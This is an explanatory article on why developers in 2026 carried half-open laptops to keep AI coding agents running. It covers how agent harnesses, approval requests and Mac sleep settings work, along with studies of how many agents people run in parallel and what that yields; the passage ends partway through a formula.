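# Why developers carried half-open laptops to keep AI coding agents running, and what it shows about supervising many agents

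## What did the reports of May 2026 describe?

In May 2026, journalists reported that people who ran AI coding agents on their laptops were carrying them around half-open to keep the agents running. A coding agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop, letting it read files, write code, run commands and react to the results. Most laptops go to sleep when the lid shuts, which stops any agent running on them. Business Insider described the habit on 12 May. Three days later, Semafor repeated its description of people "carrying half-open laptops through airports, offices, and ice rinks" and linked the habit to the number of projects that one person now keeps going at once.

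Running an agent this way requires a computer that stays awake and a person who permits certain actions, answers questions and reviews the result. These two needs are easy to confuse. A half-open lid serves both, since it keeps the machine running and the screen within reach. Following one small repair from start to finish shows where each need comes from.

### One bug fix, from prompt to finished change

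Suppose a website shows the words "Login failed" to people who have just logged in successfully. A developer opens a coding agent in the folder that holds the site's code and types a request: find out why the message is wrong, correct it and run the tests. (Tests are small programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should.)

The request goes first to the harness, the program around the model. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are both harnesses. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects their output and manages permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt, a long text containing general instructions, a list of the tools the model can use, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when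 it must ask permission, the name of the working folder, and finally the developer's message. The harness then sends the prompt over the internet to the model, which normally runs on OpenAI's servers.

The model can reply with a message for the developer or with a tool call, which is a request for the harness to carry out a command. For the login bug, it would probably start by requesting a search for "Login failed". The harness runs the search on the laptop, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model then requests the file containing the phrase, and the harness sends its contents. The model requests an edit to the file in the same way. A repair this small might take five or six such rounds, but Bolin noted that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before handing control back.

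The agent then needs to run the tests. Depending on the settings, the harness may first send the developer an approval request, which pauses the work until the developer answers. Chen (2026), in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, gave an example in which Codex asks to run a project's tests and offers three answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again about commands that start the same way; or no. If the developer is away, the agent does nothing until they return and choose one, even if the laptop stays awake.

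Suppose the developer agrees, the tests run, and one fails because it checks for the old wording. The harness passes the failure to the model, the model requests another edit, and the tests run again. When the model has no more tool calls to request, it writes a closing message, which may report that the job is done or contain a question for the developer. Everything from the developer's request to this message is one turn. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documentation defines a turn as "A single user request and the agent work that follows."

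What the developer looks at next is the diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds to the code and removes from it. Chen showed one for much the same kind of job, a reworded login message. For the invented bug it might look like this:

```
- show_message("Login failed")
+ show_message("You are logged in")
```

The minus sign marks a line the agent removed, and the plus sign marks a line it added. Anyone can check these two lines in a few seconds. A change across forty files takes much longer to check, and the agent's closing message, however confident it sounds, is no substitute for reading the change.

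If the developer now asks for friendlier wording, a new turn begins in the same session. A session, which OpenAI calls a thread, is one agent's ongoing conversation and work on one task. Bolin explained that Codex resends the conversation history to the model with each request, including earlier commands and their results. The harness on the laptop therefore holds the conversation, runs the commands and starts each next step, rather than just displaying work done elsewhere. When the harness stops, the model receives no further requests, even though it runs on a server that never sleeps.

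The agent needs the laptop throughout the turn, but it needs the developer only when it asks for approval, has a question, or finishes the turn, when someone has to judge the diff and decide what comes next. Developers can reduce the approval requests by granting standing permissions, as in Chen's example, but they still have to answer questions and review diffs.

A developer can run several sessions at once. Chen described a part of Codex that starts a separate copy of the agent's core for each thread, and wrote that the desktop app had to "orchestrate many Codex agents in parallel". While one agent tests the login page, the developer can have another work on a different bug. ByteByteGo reported that OpenAI's engineers give Codex repetitive, well-defined work such as renaming things and writing tests. Such tasks are easy to start in parallel because each needs only a short description and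 they seldom depend on one another.

### The articles

Two other outlets retold Business Insider's article, Semafor very briefly and the news site Flalingo at slightly greater length. These second-hand accounts agree on the outline. Semafor's quotation mentioned airports, offices and ice rinks, and Flalingo added school halls and gyms. Flalingo also named Geoff Chan, Alison Kaizer and Arav Jain, who had told Business Insider how AI tools had changed their daily routines. Semafor quoted an unnamed user who suspected that other people saw her as a middle-aged version of an "iPad kid", a child who cannot be parted from a tablet.

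Flalingo explains that Claude Code and Codex need an active connection and a device that stays awake, and that closing the laptop cuts the connection and loses the progress. The loss of progress is doubtful, at least for Codex, because Chen wrote that Codex saves each thread's history so that a program can reconnect and continue the conversation. Closing the lid should therefore interrupt the work and perhaps spoil a half-finished command, but not erase what the agent had already done. The interruption is still a nuisance to someone who expected to find a finished change on arrival.

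Semafor's item is only a few sentences long and draws on its writer's own experience. The writer says it becomes hard to leave the computer after starting to use a harness like Codex, because "perhaps a dozen different projects" are running and the agents need steering. Later discussion of the half-open laptops tends to start from that figure, which is the writer's own estimate, not a count. A project is also a looser unit than a session, because one project may have three agents working on it while another sits untouched until evening.

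Semafor also treated the two needs as one. Its first sentence is about checking in with agents, which concerns a person's decisions, but its second says the problem is that the programs work on desktop computers, which concerns where the harness runs. The writer thought a feature OpenAI had launched that week, which let users message Codex from the ChatGPT phone app, "may solve this problem", although sending a decision from a phone does not by itself keep a laptop awake. The writer also looked ahead to a time when people would be connected to teams of agents around the clock, just as mobile phones now keep them reachable.

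Engineers at OpenAI knew about the problem of sleeping laptops three months before these articles. In February 2026, Chen described a planned change that would let the text-based version of Codex connect to an agent on a remote machine, "continuing work even if the laptop sleeps or disconnects".

Office workers have also carried laptops half-open for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Do Macbook users where you work*, an undated discussion on the Straight Dope message board, one person did it to let a long download finish. Another worked at a company whose Dell laptops required the username and password three times and then had trouble rejoining the office network, so many colleagues carried them with an arm inside to keep them open. At a third workplace, the laptops connected to specialised hardware that did not work well after a sleep. A half-open laptop in a departure lounge is therefore weak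 evidence that its owner is running a coding agent, unless the owner says so.

### Mockery and defence

The articles drew a good deal of scorn. Commenters on the discussion site Lemmy, below HertzDentalBar's post *AI coders are carrying half-open laptops* and in *Can’t you just disable sleep on close?* from the same discussion, told the laptop carriers to change their power settings or run the work on a server. They added that people had been keeping laptops awake long before AI. In *Show HN*, a post on the technology forum Hacker News, kageroumado reported that some carriers had defended the habit. They said they needed the laptop awake only now and then, and that forgetting to switch off a sleep-blocking app and finding a flat battery in the bag was worse than carrying it half-open.

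The server advice is technically sound. Chen described a version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's own machines and keeps working after the user closes the browser tab. The user's laptop can be off during such a session, known as a cloud session. The advice about power settings is weaker than the people who gave it supposed. It keeps the computer awake, but nobody can read an approval request on a laptop that is shut inside a backpack. Someone who wants to answer within a minute or two therefore has a reason to keep the screen in view. Some commenters also anticipated this problem and suggested letting the agent proceed without confirmation and send a message to the phone when it finishes. That removes the waiting, but it lets the agent run commands that no one has looked at.

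Other readers thought the laptops were beside the point. One commenter under HertzDentalBar's post wrote that the real subject was people addicted to using AI. Another, in *Can’t you just disable sleep on close?*, asked why tools sold as a way to get things done faster had led people to work at all hours, including during time with their children. Some owners thought it unwise to run their laptops closed because the machines shed heat around the keyboard. A few readers doubted the story and suspected it was an advertisement or made up.

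The reports seem unlikely to have been made up entirely. A post by kageroumado, written about a month after what it called a wave of posts and tweets, mentioned engineers with propped-open MacBooks in cafes and parks. kageroumado had also built an app that keeps a Mac awake only while an agent is working. One person replied that they had needed such a thing the day before and would need it again that day. These accounts are not fully independent, since some of the posts may have been reactions to the articles. But they come from people with different interests in the matter, and they describe the same behaviour and mostly the same motive.

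No one knows how common the behaviour is. Business Insider's reporter looked for people who carry their laptops half-open and found some, but nobody counted the coding agent users who shut theirs. Counting open laptops in an airport would not give a reliable figure, because it would include people waiting for a slow download and miss anyone who had changed a setting or was using a cloud session. An estimate would need a survey of agent users or providers' records of where sessions run and when they break off.

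People also reported their own motives, either to a reporter or to strangers online. Needing to keep an agent running is a respectable reason to give for having a laptop open at an ice rink. Someone who could have changed the setting but kept the lid open anyway may have wanted to keep watching the agent, and it is hard to tell these motives apart from an interview.

The accounts by Semafor and Flalingo contain no evidence about the quality of the agents' work. Neither outlet described any change that an agent made while its owner was walking through an airport, or reported whether the owner read the diff, whether the tests passed, or whether the software was still in use a month later. An agent left running for an hour may produce a working feature, or it may work for the whole hour from a misreading of the request that its owner could have corrected within two minutes.

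## Why does closing the laptop stop the agent?

Closing the lid stops the agent because a sleeping laptop can't run any programs, including the harness that sends requests to the model.

In the login repair example, the next step after changing the code is to run the tests. The server streams the model's reply back in small pieces. The harness runs the test command in that reply and sends the output back to the model.

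The effect of closing the lid depends on when in this sequence it happens. If the reply is still arriving, the connection breaks and the rest never reaches the laptop. Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support team, explained in *When OS Sleep disabling network access* that a Mac's processor stops when it sleeps, so it can't run the networking software. The harness can request the reply again after the laptop wakes because, as Bolin explained, every request from Codex carries the whole conversation.

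If the lid shuts during the tests, the test program freezes. The laptop keeps its memory during sleep, so the program normally continues from the same point when the lid opens. The gap can still cause errors in some programs. For example, a test that waits up to ten seconds for a database on another machine to respond may fail because two hours have passed, and the agent may then try to fix code that wasn't broken. Closing the lid does the least harm while the agent is waiting for approval, because nothing is running then.

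Quinn admitted to glossing over some subtleties. For example, a sleeping Mac can wake briefly so that other people can reach its shared services, according to Apple's *Set sleep and wake settings for your Mac*. These wakes are too short for an agent to finish another forty minutes of work.

### What a closed lid destroys and what it leaves

Flalingo's statement that closing the laptop loses the progress is wrong for Claude Code, as it is for Codex. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the laptop as the work proceeds, and it copies every file before editing it. A developer who reopens the laptop can type `claude --continue` and pick up the same conversation. Even a battery that runs flat during sleep need not destroy anything. Mac laptops save their open apps and documents each time they go to sleep, a feature covered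 in Apple's *What is safe sleep on Mac?*

The saved copies cover only files on the laptop. Anthropic warns that Claude Code cannot take such copies of databases or other remote systems. Closing the lid partway through a change to a live database could therefore cause problems that the stored conversation cannot fix.

People who carried their laptops open still spoke of losing work. The maker of a small app called NoSleep wrote on Product Hunt that closing the lid "kills my AI agent mid-task", and that a 20-minute run was too much to lose. This fits Anthropic's account. If the broken connection ends the turn with an error, the files and the conversation survive, but someone has to open the laptop and tell the agent to continue.

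### Idle sleep and lid-close sleep

A Mac has several kinds of sleep, and the harnesses already prevent one of them. *Keeping (and losing) track of Mac sleep settings* (Fleishman, 2026) distinguishes display sleep, which only turns off the screen, from system sleep, which stops the whole machine. Display sleep does not affect an agent. System sleep can start after a period without use (idle sleep) or when someone shuts the lid (lid-close sleep), and macOS treats these two cases differently.

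Any program can hold off idle sleep by creating what Apple calls an assertion, a notice to the operating system that work is in progress. Apple supplies a command, `caffeinate`, that does this for people who work in a terminal. Apple's *man caffeinate* (2012), the command's manual page, gives this example:

```
caffeinate -i make
```

Here `make` is a long job that builds a program, and the Mac will not go into idle sleep until the job finishes. Claude Code uses the same command automatically. According to kageroumado, it creates a five-minute assertion at the start of a turn and renews it until the turn ends. An agent can therefore work for hours on an open laptop that nobody touches.

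The assertion does not prevent sleep when the lid closes. According to a comment in Apple's *IOPMLib.h*, a file that lists the power-management functions open to programmers, a Mac with such an assertion "may still sleep for lid close, Apple menu, low battery, or other sleep reasons". The same file explains that before idle sleep, macOS notifies registered programs, and any of them can veto the sleep. Before a sleep they cannot veto, macOS only gives them notice. They have up to 30 seconds to tidy up, and then the machine sleeps whether they have finished or not.

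Apple has long intended its laptops to sleep when the lid closes. Its 2007 *I/O Kit Power Management Release Notes* grouped lid-close sleep with sleep caused by overheating or a nearly empty battery, and stated that no programming interface allowed an application to prevent any of them. The rule makes sense because a closed laptop is probably about to go into a bag.

`caffeinate` also has a stronger option, `-s`, which blocks system sleep. Fleishman took the matching entry in the Mac's power report to mean that the machine would not sleep even on a direct command, but according to Crafter's *awake*, the page for a keep-awake tool, closing the lid forces sleep whatever assertions are in place. Apple limits the option to mains power, so the disagreement hardly matters to someone carrying a laptop through an airport.

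Apple supports one way of working with the lid shut, using the laptop as a desktop computer. An old manual, Apple's *Using Your MacBook with the Display Closed*, required an external monitor, a keyboard, a mouse and a power outlet. The guide to current MacBook Pros, Apple's *Connect an external display to MacBook Pro*, mentions only the display and accessories, but kageroumado wrote that a Mac on battery power still goes to sleep in this setup. One person who replied had bought a plug that imitates a monitor and found that the laptop often slept anyway, possibly because it wasn't connected to power.

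Windows and Linux make the lid easier to control. Windows has a setting for what closing the lid does, with "Do nothing" among the choices, and it can be set separately for battery and mains power. On most Linux laptops, a system program called systemd-logind suspends the machine by default when the lid closes. An administrator can change that with one line in its configuration file, `HandleLidSwitch=ignore`. On Linux too, idle sleep is separate from sleep caused by closing the lid. Debian's *caffeinate*, a different program from Apple's of the same name, stops a Linux desktop from suspending itself during a long command. Some of the people who told Mac owners to change their power settings may have been thinking of Windows or Linux, since the settings screens on a Mac offer no such choice for the lid.

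### Turning sleep off altogether

A Mac does have a switch that overrides the lid, but only an administrator can use it, and only from the command line:

```
sudo pmset -a disablesleep 1
```

The same command with a 0 at the end restores normal sleep. Apple does not document the setting, according to meshulga, whose tool *agentawake* depends on it. meshulga verified the setting on one recent laptop and one version of macOS, and the tool's installer tests it on each new machine before continuing.

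The `disablesleep` switch is cruder than an assertion. macOS removes an assertion when the program holding it crashes, so Apple could promise that a crashed program would not keep a Mac awake indefinitely. The `disablesleep` setting applies to the whole machine and stays on until something turns it off. It also turns off low-battery sleep, as NoSleep's maker explained on Product Hunt after leaving the app on overnight and finding the Mac dead at 0%.

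Heat is harder to judge. One person in the discussion of kageroumado's post had kept a laptop awake in a backpack 15 years earlier to listen to music, and it overheated and shut down several times. Another replied that this was true of Macs with Intel processors but not of those with Apple's newer chips, and a third asked why the newer ones had fans, in that case. None of them offered measurements. The agent loop takes little computing on the laptop because the model runs elsewhere, and the harness needs very little power while it waits for a reply. But the tests and builds that the agent starts can be demanding, and a bag has less air than a desk to carry their heat away.

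### Tools that follow the agent's turns

By about June 2026, several developers had written small tools that use this switch only while an agent is working. One of them, agentawake, uses hooks, which are commands that a harness runs automatically at fixed moments. One hook creates a marker file, called a token, when the developer submits a prompt, and another deletes it when the turn ends. agentawake turns sleep off while any valid token exists and back on when none is left, so with three sessions running, the laptop stays awake until the last one finishes.

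A harness that crashes in the middle of a turn never runs the second hook. meshulga therefore added a check that runs about once a minute and deletes the tokens of programs that have stopped, along with any tokens that have passed a maximum age.

kageroumado's app, Adrafinil, follows turns in much the same way and adds limits for the conditions inside a bag. It lets the Mac sleep if the battery runs low or the temperature passes a threshold, which the owner can set to something like 60 °C. A chime sounds as the lid closes to confirm that the laptop is staying awake. The limits protect the laptop at the agent's expense, since a long build that heats the machine too much will stop before it is done. Crafter chose a simpler design, a timer that restores normal sleep after an hour unless the user asks for longer. A timer needs no hooks, but it can run out before the agent finishes or keep the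 laptop awake long afterwards.

Most of the reasons people gave for not leaving sleep off involved forgetting that it was off. Some of the laptop carriers feared finding a flat battery in the bag, which had happened to the maker of NoSleep. Fleishman described a milder case, in which the display on a studio Mac would not turn off. The cause was Amphetamine, a keep-awake app that Fleishman had forgotten installing. Its icon was hidden, and finding it took a search through several settings screens and a diagnostic command. Someone in the Adrafinil discussion complained instead that the screen stays lit under a closed lid when `disablesleep` is on, and had written another tool to deal with it.

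None of these tools can answer an approval request. An agent waiting for an answer has not ended its turn, so by meshulga's description the token would remain, and the laptop would stay awake in the bag, doing no work, until someone answered or the token grew too old. When the turn ends, the Mac goes to sleep, and a developer who thinks of a follow-up request on the bus cannot send it. kageroumado told one person with a similar need that Adrafinil prevents sleep but cannot wake a sleeping Mac.

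Even a laptop that stays awake can lose its connection. When it leaves the range of the office Wi-Fi, it can't reach the model until it joins another network, such as a phone's hotspot.

### Running the agent on another computer

Developers could avoid the problem long before May 2026 by moving the harness off the laptop. The table compares the choices.

| Where the harness runs | Does it keep working when the laptop sleeps? | What it asks of the developer |
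|---|---|---|
| Laptop | No | An open lid, or a tool that blocks lid-close sleep |
| Always-on desktop at home or work | Yes | A second computer, and a safe way to reach it from outside |
| Rented server | Yes | A regular fee, set-up work, and copies of the code and credentials |
| Provider's server (a cloud session) | Yes | Giving the provider access to the code, and tests that can run there |

People usually reach a desktop or a rented server through SSH, which opens a command line on a distant computer over an encrypted connection. The laptop then serves as a screen and keyboard. When the laptop sleeps, the connection drops, and a program started over SSH, such as the agent, often stops with it. Many developers start the agent inside tmux, a program that keeps the command line running on the distant machine so that they can reconnect later from the same laptop or another.

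Running the agent on a separate machine can remove many approval requests as well as the sleep problem. A developer can set up a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, and let the agent work there without asking permission for each command. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the developer can delete the virtual machine and make a new one. The agent can still do damage elsewhere, because any passwords or keys on the virtual machine still work on the systems they open.

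The advantage of running an agent on a laptop is that the developer's files and tools are already there. According to Anthropic, when a developer starts Claude Code in a project folder, it can read the project's files, run any command the developer could run, and see uncommitted changes, which are edits not yet recorded in the project's history. A cloud session usually starts with a copy of the code from an online repository. That copy lacks uncommitted changes and any files that developers deliberately keep out of repositories, such as those holding passwords and access keys.

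Tests are often the hardest thing to move. They may need a database full of sample data, a particular version of some other program, or a device plugged into the laptop. An iPhone app has to be built on a Mac, so an ordinary Linux server won't work. An employer may also allow its code on the laptops it manages but forbid staff to copy it to a server they rent themselves, or to give its keys to another firm's cloud service.

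A rented server also costs money every month, a desktop uses electricity all night, and someone has to keep either one up to date. A day or two of set-up is soon worthwhile for someone who runs agents all day, but not for someone whose agent needs another ten minutes while they walk to a meeting and who can hold the lid open at no cost. OpenAI later made it possible to move a Codex session from one machine to another, which helps in such cases, but in May 2026 most people had to choose a host before they started.

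No survey shows how much each of these obstacles mattered. They follow from how the tools work, but the developers kageroumado described carrying half-open laptops gave a simpler reason. They said they needed the laptop awake only now and then.

### Did the carriers simply not know better?

Many of the people who laughed at the open laptops thought developers didn't know about software that already solved the problem. One commenter below kageroumado's post was confused that everyone using AI kept reinventing existing solutions, and another was baffled that so few people knew about Amphetamine. There is some evidence for this view. Amphetamine's *Why does my still Mac sleep when closing its display/lid* describes a setting, available since version 5.0, that keeps a Mac awake with the lid down. A third commenter admitted to asking Claude to build whatever they needed without first looking for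 an existing program. NoSleep's maker went three months without fully closing the laptop before writing the app. Even Fleishman, who has written about technology for nearly 30 years, did not remember ever seeing `caffeinate`, which Apple had introduced 13 years earlier.

Some of the advice was wrong. People recommended `caffeinate`, which does not keep a Mac awake on battery power with the lid closed. One commenter pointed out that Amphetamine can stop when a chosen app closes, but kageroumado replied that this does not help because Claude Code and Codex stay open after a turn, waiting for the next message. To make Amphetamine behave like Adrafinil, a user would have to write hooks that start and stop it for Claude Code and a script that watches for activity in Codex. They would also need an optional add-on to keep the Mac from sleeping when they plug in or unplug the power cable with the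 lid shut.

Ignorance of the alternatives therefore explains only some of the open laptops. Amphetamine could keep a closed Mac awake, and a server could make the laptop unnecessary, but neither quite gave developers what they wanted, a laptop that stayed awake for one task and then slept as usual. That became easy only when the tools of 2026 appeared. A developer who knows about these tools and still carries the laptop open for hours probably wants to see the screen.

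## How many agents do developers run at once, and what do they gain?

Most developers run one or two agents at a time. The few who run more seem to get more done, but nobody has yet measured how much of the difference comes from the extra agents.

People start a second session because the first one leaves them waiting. Zed, which makes a code editor, reports on its *Agent Metrics* page that the median response time is about 37 to 80 seconds, depending on the agent or model. That wait is hardly worth filling, but the slowest tenth of responses take at least four minutes, and in one case more than ten. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) notes that a long task can occupy an agent for minutes or hours, so a user can hand out other tasks in the meantime and step in when an agent needs something.

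Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several sessions, and found that waiting was usually what led them to do so. One participant recalled sitting idle while code compiled, but now, with five or six sessions running, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

### Keeping the sessions apart

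Two agents working in the same folder can interfere with each other's work. If one runs the tests while the other is halfway through an edit, the tests may fail for a reason unrelated to the first agent's task.

The usual remedy is a worktree, a feature of Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code. Anthropic defines a worktree as a separate working directory with its own files and branch, which shares the project's recorded history. (A branch is a line of changes that stays apart from the main version until someone merges it.) For the login repair, a developer could type:

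```
git worktree add -b fix-login ../site-login
```

This creates a second folder, `site-login`, with its own copy of the project's recorded files and a new branch called `fix-login`. One agent works there and another works in the original folder, so neither changes the other's files.

The agents' changes still have to be merged. Git can merge two branches automatically if they changed different parts of the code, but if both changed the same lines, it stops and a person has to choose. Even a merge without conflicts can break the software. For example, if one agent renames a function while another writes new code that uses the old name, each branch passes its tests but the combined version fails. Worktrees separate only files, so two sessions that use the same test database can still interfere with each other.

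Eleven of the 14 people whom Long and colleagues interviewed therefore divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. The researchers built a planning tool that looks for such overlaps. In their example, an invented support website, one task splits a long list of tickets into pages and another lets users export the list. Both change the same file, so the tool recommends doing them one after the other. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents* likewise advises developers to put tasks that share files into a single session, in sequence. One interviewee had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in turn would have. Another set no boundaries and resolved the conflicts afterwards.

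### Sessions and subagents

One session can also start its own helper agents, called subagents. It divides the developer's task among them and collects their results. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists a command that splits a large change into 5 to 30 units and gives each to a subagent in its own worktree.

Someone who claims to run thirty agents may therefore be holding a single conversation, while someone with four separate sessions has four conversations to remember, any of which may need an answer at any moment. The handbook treats the number of decisions a person has to make as the tightest limit on parallel work, and compares three sessions that keep asking questions to three colleagues interrupting at once. Subagents reduce the interruptions, but not the amount of changed code someone has to read at the end.

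### How many sessions people run

Usage records are the best evidence because they do not depend on memory. Johnston and colleagues, who work for OpenAI or under contract to it, examined Codex use in the week before 11 June 2026. For each user, they found the largest number of turns running at once, counting only turns in different threads that overlapped for at least 30 seconds. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, from the Substack newsletter jellyfishresearch, reports a similar analysis of 30 days of Claude Code records.

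*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by the research organisation METR, looks at fewer people more closely. It covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. It reports the average number of agents during the time when at least one session was active, while the two larger studies report a peak. Long and colleagues asked their interviewees how many agents they ran.

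| Who | What the figure counts | One or a few | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex users on company plans (Johnston and colleagues) | Peak in one week | 67.4% never overlapped turns | Most of the rest peaked at two |
| Codex users on personal plans (same study) | Peak in one week | 63.9% never overlapped turns | Most of the rest peaked at two |
| OpenAI's own staff (same study) | Peak in one week | 10.7% never overlapped turns | 28.6% reached five or more |
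| Claude Code users (jellyfishresearch) | Peak in 30 days | 84% peaked at one or two | 4.7% reached four or more |
| Seven METR staff (METR) | Average while active, without subagents | 1.05 to 1.52 for six people | 2.32 for one person |
| 14 experienced parallel users (Long and colleagues) | Usual number, by their own account | Three for eight people | Highest ever: three to eight for most |

Outside OpenAI, heavy parallel use was thus confined to a small minority. Peak counts overstate how common it was, because a user who ran four sessions for one minute counts as a four-session user for the whole month. In the Claude Code records, only 6.1% of active time involved more than one agent. Even users who had reached four or more agents spent over 80% of their active time with just one.

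Johnston and colleagues explain that OpenAI's staff are unusual because they know the tools well, can use them without limit, and share tips. Even so, the median employee had Codex turns running for only 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of turns in a day, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. The interviewees in *ParallelPilot* are also unusual, since the researchers asked for people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions. One of them had sent small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions.

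OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), published on 2 June, gives a higher count than OpenAI's other one. Roughly half of Codex users had more than one task running at some point during the day, up from less than a third in mid-April. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that about two thirds never overlapped turns in a week, since a week offers more chances to overlap than a day. The daily figure may cover only people who used Codex that day, who are likely to be heavier users than those who opened it once in a week. It may also include overlaps of a few seconds. If the rise since April was real, the June figures will be too low by the end of the year.

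Named engineers give a wider range. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, Sid Bidasaria of Anthropic mentioned at the end of an interview that a few agents had been running throughout. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Niklas Gustavsson, Spotify's chief architect, described keeping five to ten Claude sessions open in terminal tabs, each with a matching worktree. Olga Kundzich, the founder of Moderne, told LeadDev that a developer can manage "a couple of parallel sessions at most", because each one needs planning at the start, answers along the way and review at the end. All three accounts have a commercial interest behind them. Anthropic makes Claude Code, employs Bidasaria and published Gustavsson's interview, while Moderne offers a different way to automate code changes.

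These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an open session doesn't always have an agent working in it. The busiest person in METR's study often had more than ten terminal sessions open but averaged 2.32 working agents, or 2.74 counting subagents. The other sessions were waiting for a reply or had finished. Semafor's "dozen different projects" could describe a similar mix of working and idle sessions.

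### What the extra sessions produce

None of these studies had the same developers do similar tasks with one agent and with several, which would be the ideal comparison. The closest to an experiment is a trial of AI tools in general, whose organisers had problems partly because people had begun to use agents in parallel.

METR's first trial, in early 2025, randomly assigned real tasks to be done with or without AI, and experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with it. A second trial, which began in August 2025, collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no change, and the range for the original group ran from 38% less time to 9% more.

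METR considered even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial missed the work they expected AI to help with most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

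Task times were also hard to measure, because developers had to report how long each task took and those who used agents often did something unrelated while they waited. Suppose someone starts an agent on a bug at 10:00, works on another project until 10:40 and then spends ten minutes checking the result. The bug took 50 minutes by the clock, but perhaps only twelve minutes of the developer's attention. Recording 50 minutes makes the agent look slow, while recording twelve leaves out any time lost switching between the two jobs. METR judged this problem less serious than the missing people and tasks, but it affects the developers who run several agents.

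The transcript study estimated time savings without timing developers directly. METR used an AI model to estimate from each transcript how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. It divided this by the time the person had spent, measured as the number of ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Each period counted once, however many sessions the person was using. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, and people who ran more agents at once tended to save more. The person who averaged 2.32 agents had an 11.6-fold saving, compared with 2.1-fold for the person who averaged 1.05.

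METR called its figures a soft upper limit on the true gain, so the case for parallel work may be weaker than it looks. The model's time estimates were usually longer than people's. Staff also used Claude for jobs they would not otherwise have done, which made up 47% of the estimated time in one person's sample. The method can miss time spent checking, since someone who reads a diff for half an hour without typing adds almost nothing to the count. Much of the pattern also depends on one person, who used Claude Code for 11 hours a day on 26 days of the month and may have been exceptional with or without ten terminals.

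The same problem undermines a comparison in the Claude Code records. jellyfishresearch reported that users who had run four or more sessions at once recorded 2.3 commits (saved bundles of changes) an hour, while the median user who never ran more than one recorded none. But the median single-session user had been active for only 0.7 hours in 30 days, against 32.5 hours for the heavy users, so this compares enthusiasts with people who had barely tried the tool. Heavy users also had far more hours in which to reach four simultaneous sessions at least once.

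Long and colleagues ran a controlled trial in which sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without a tool that planned the work, recorded what each agent did and showed which one needed attention. Developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate with the tool, which suggests that keeping track of several sessions takes a good deal of effort. The trial doesn't show whether running several sessions is better than running one, because developers ran agents in parallel in both conditions.

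Developers report gains from AI tools overall. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were a threefold increase in speed and a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work. METR staff, who knew about its earlier findings on the gap between perceived and actual gains, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

### Why more code need not mean more software

Lines of code and merged changes are not good measures of useful work, though companies often use them because they are easy to count. The login repair changed one line, and an agent could have written four hundred lines for the same bug and left the site worse. A developer can also submit the same work as one pull request (a proposal to add changes to a shared project) or as five. In METR's transcripts, the number of lines one person committed each day explained only about 46% of the variation in the estimated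 size of that day's work.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured developers' gains from AI tools at each stage from writing code to releasing software. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them and finally agents that work alone produced about 17 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

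A 30% increase in releases is still a substantial gain if the quality is good. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during the first three months after release. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use, which developers may be working on in many of their parallel sessions.

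Spotify has run into the same difficulty. Gustavsson said that engineers were submitting pull requests at least 75% more often thanks to AI, which now wrote 73% of them. The company was still trying to connect those pull requests to anything its users valued.

### Four tasks and one reviewer

Demirer and colleagues say the gain shrinks because people still have to review and combine what the agents write. This limits parallel work. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has four independent tasks, each of which takes an agent 30 minutes to do and the developer ten minutes to review.

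When a developer does four tasks one at a time, each takes 30 minutes of agent work and 10 minutes of review. All four take 160 minutes, and the developer spends 120 of them waiting. If four agents start together, they all finish after 30 minutes. The developer then reviews the results one by one and is done after 70 minutes. Running four agents makes the work a little over twice as fast, not four times, because the reviews still happen one after another.

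The table changes one number at a time.

| Invented case | In turn | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, 30 minutes of agent work, 10 of review | 160 minutes | 70 minutes |
| The same, but agents need only 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| The same as the first row, but with eight tasks | 320 minutes | 110 minutes |
| The same as the first row, but review takes 20 minutes | 200 minutes | 110 minutes |
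| The same as the first row, but review takes 2 minutes | 128 minutes | 38 minutes |

Agents that are six times faster cut the parallel time only from 70 minutes to 45, and even instant agents could not bring it below 40. Adding tasks makes better use of the first half-hour, but the developer still can't finish more than six an hour. The example also favors parallel work by assuming that no agent asks a question, every change is right the first time and the results merge without trouble.

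The model that Demirer and colleagues fitted to the GitHub data is less rigid, since extra code can make up for a little missing human effort. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and anything below 1 means that each is of limited use without more of the other. If the human effort stays fixed, their formula for passing a gain from one stage to the next becomes:

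```
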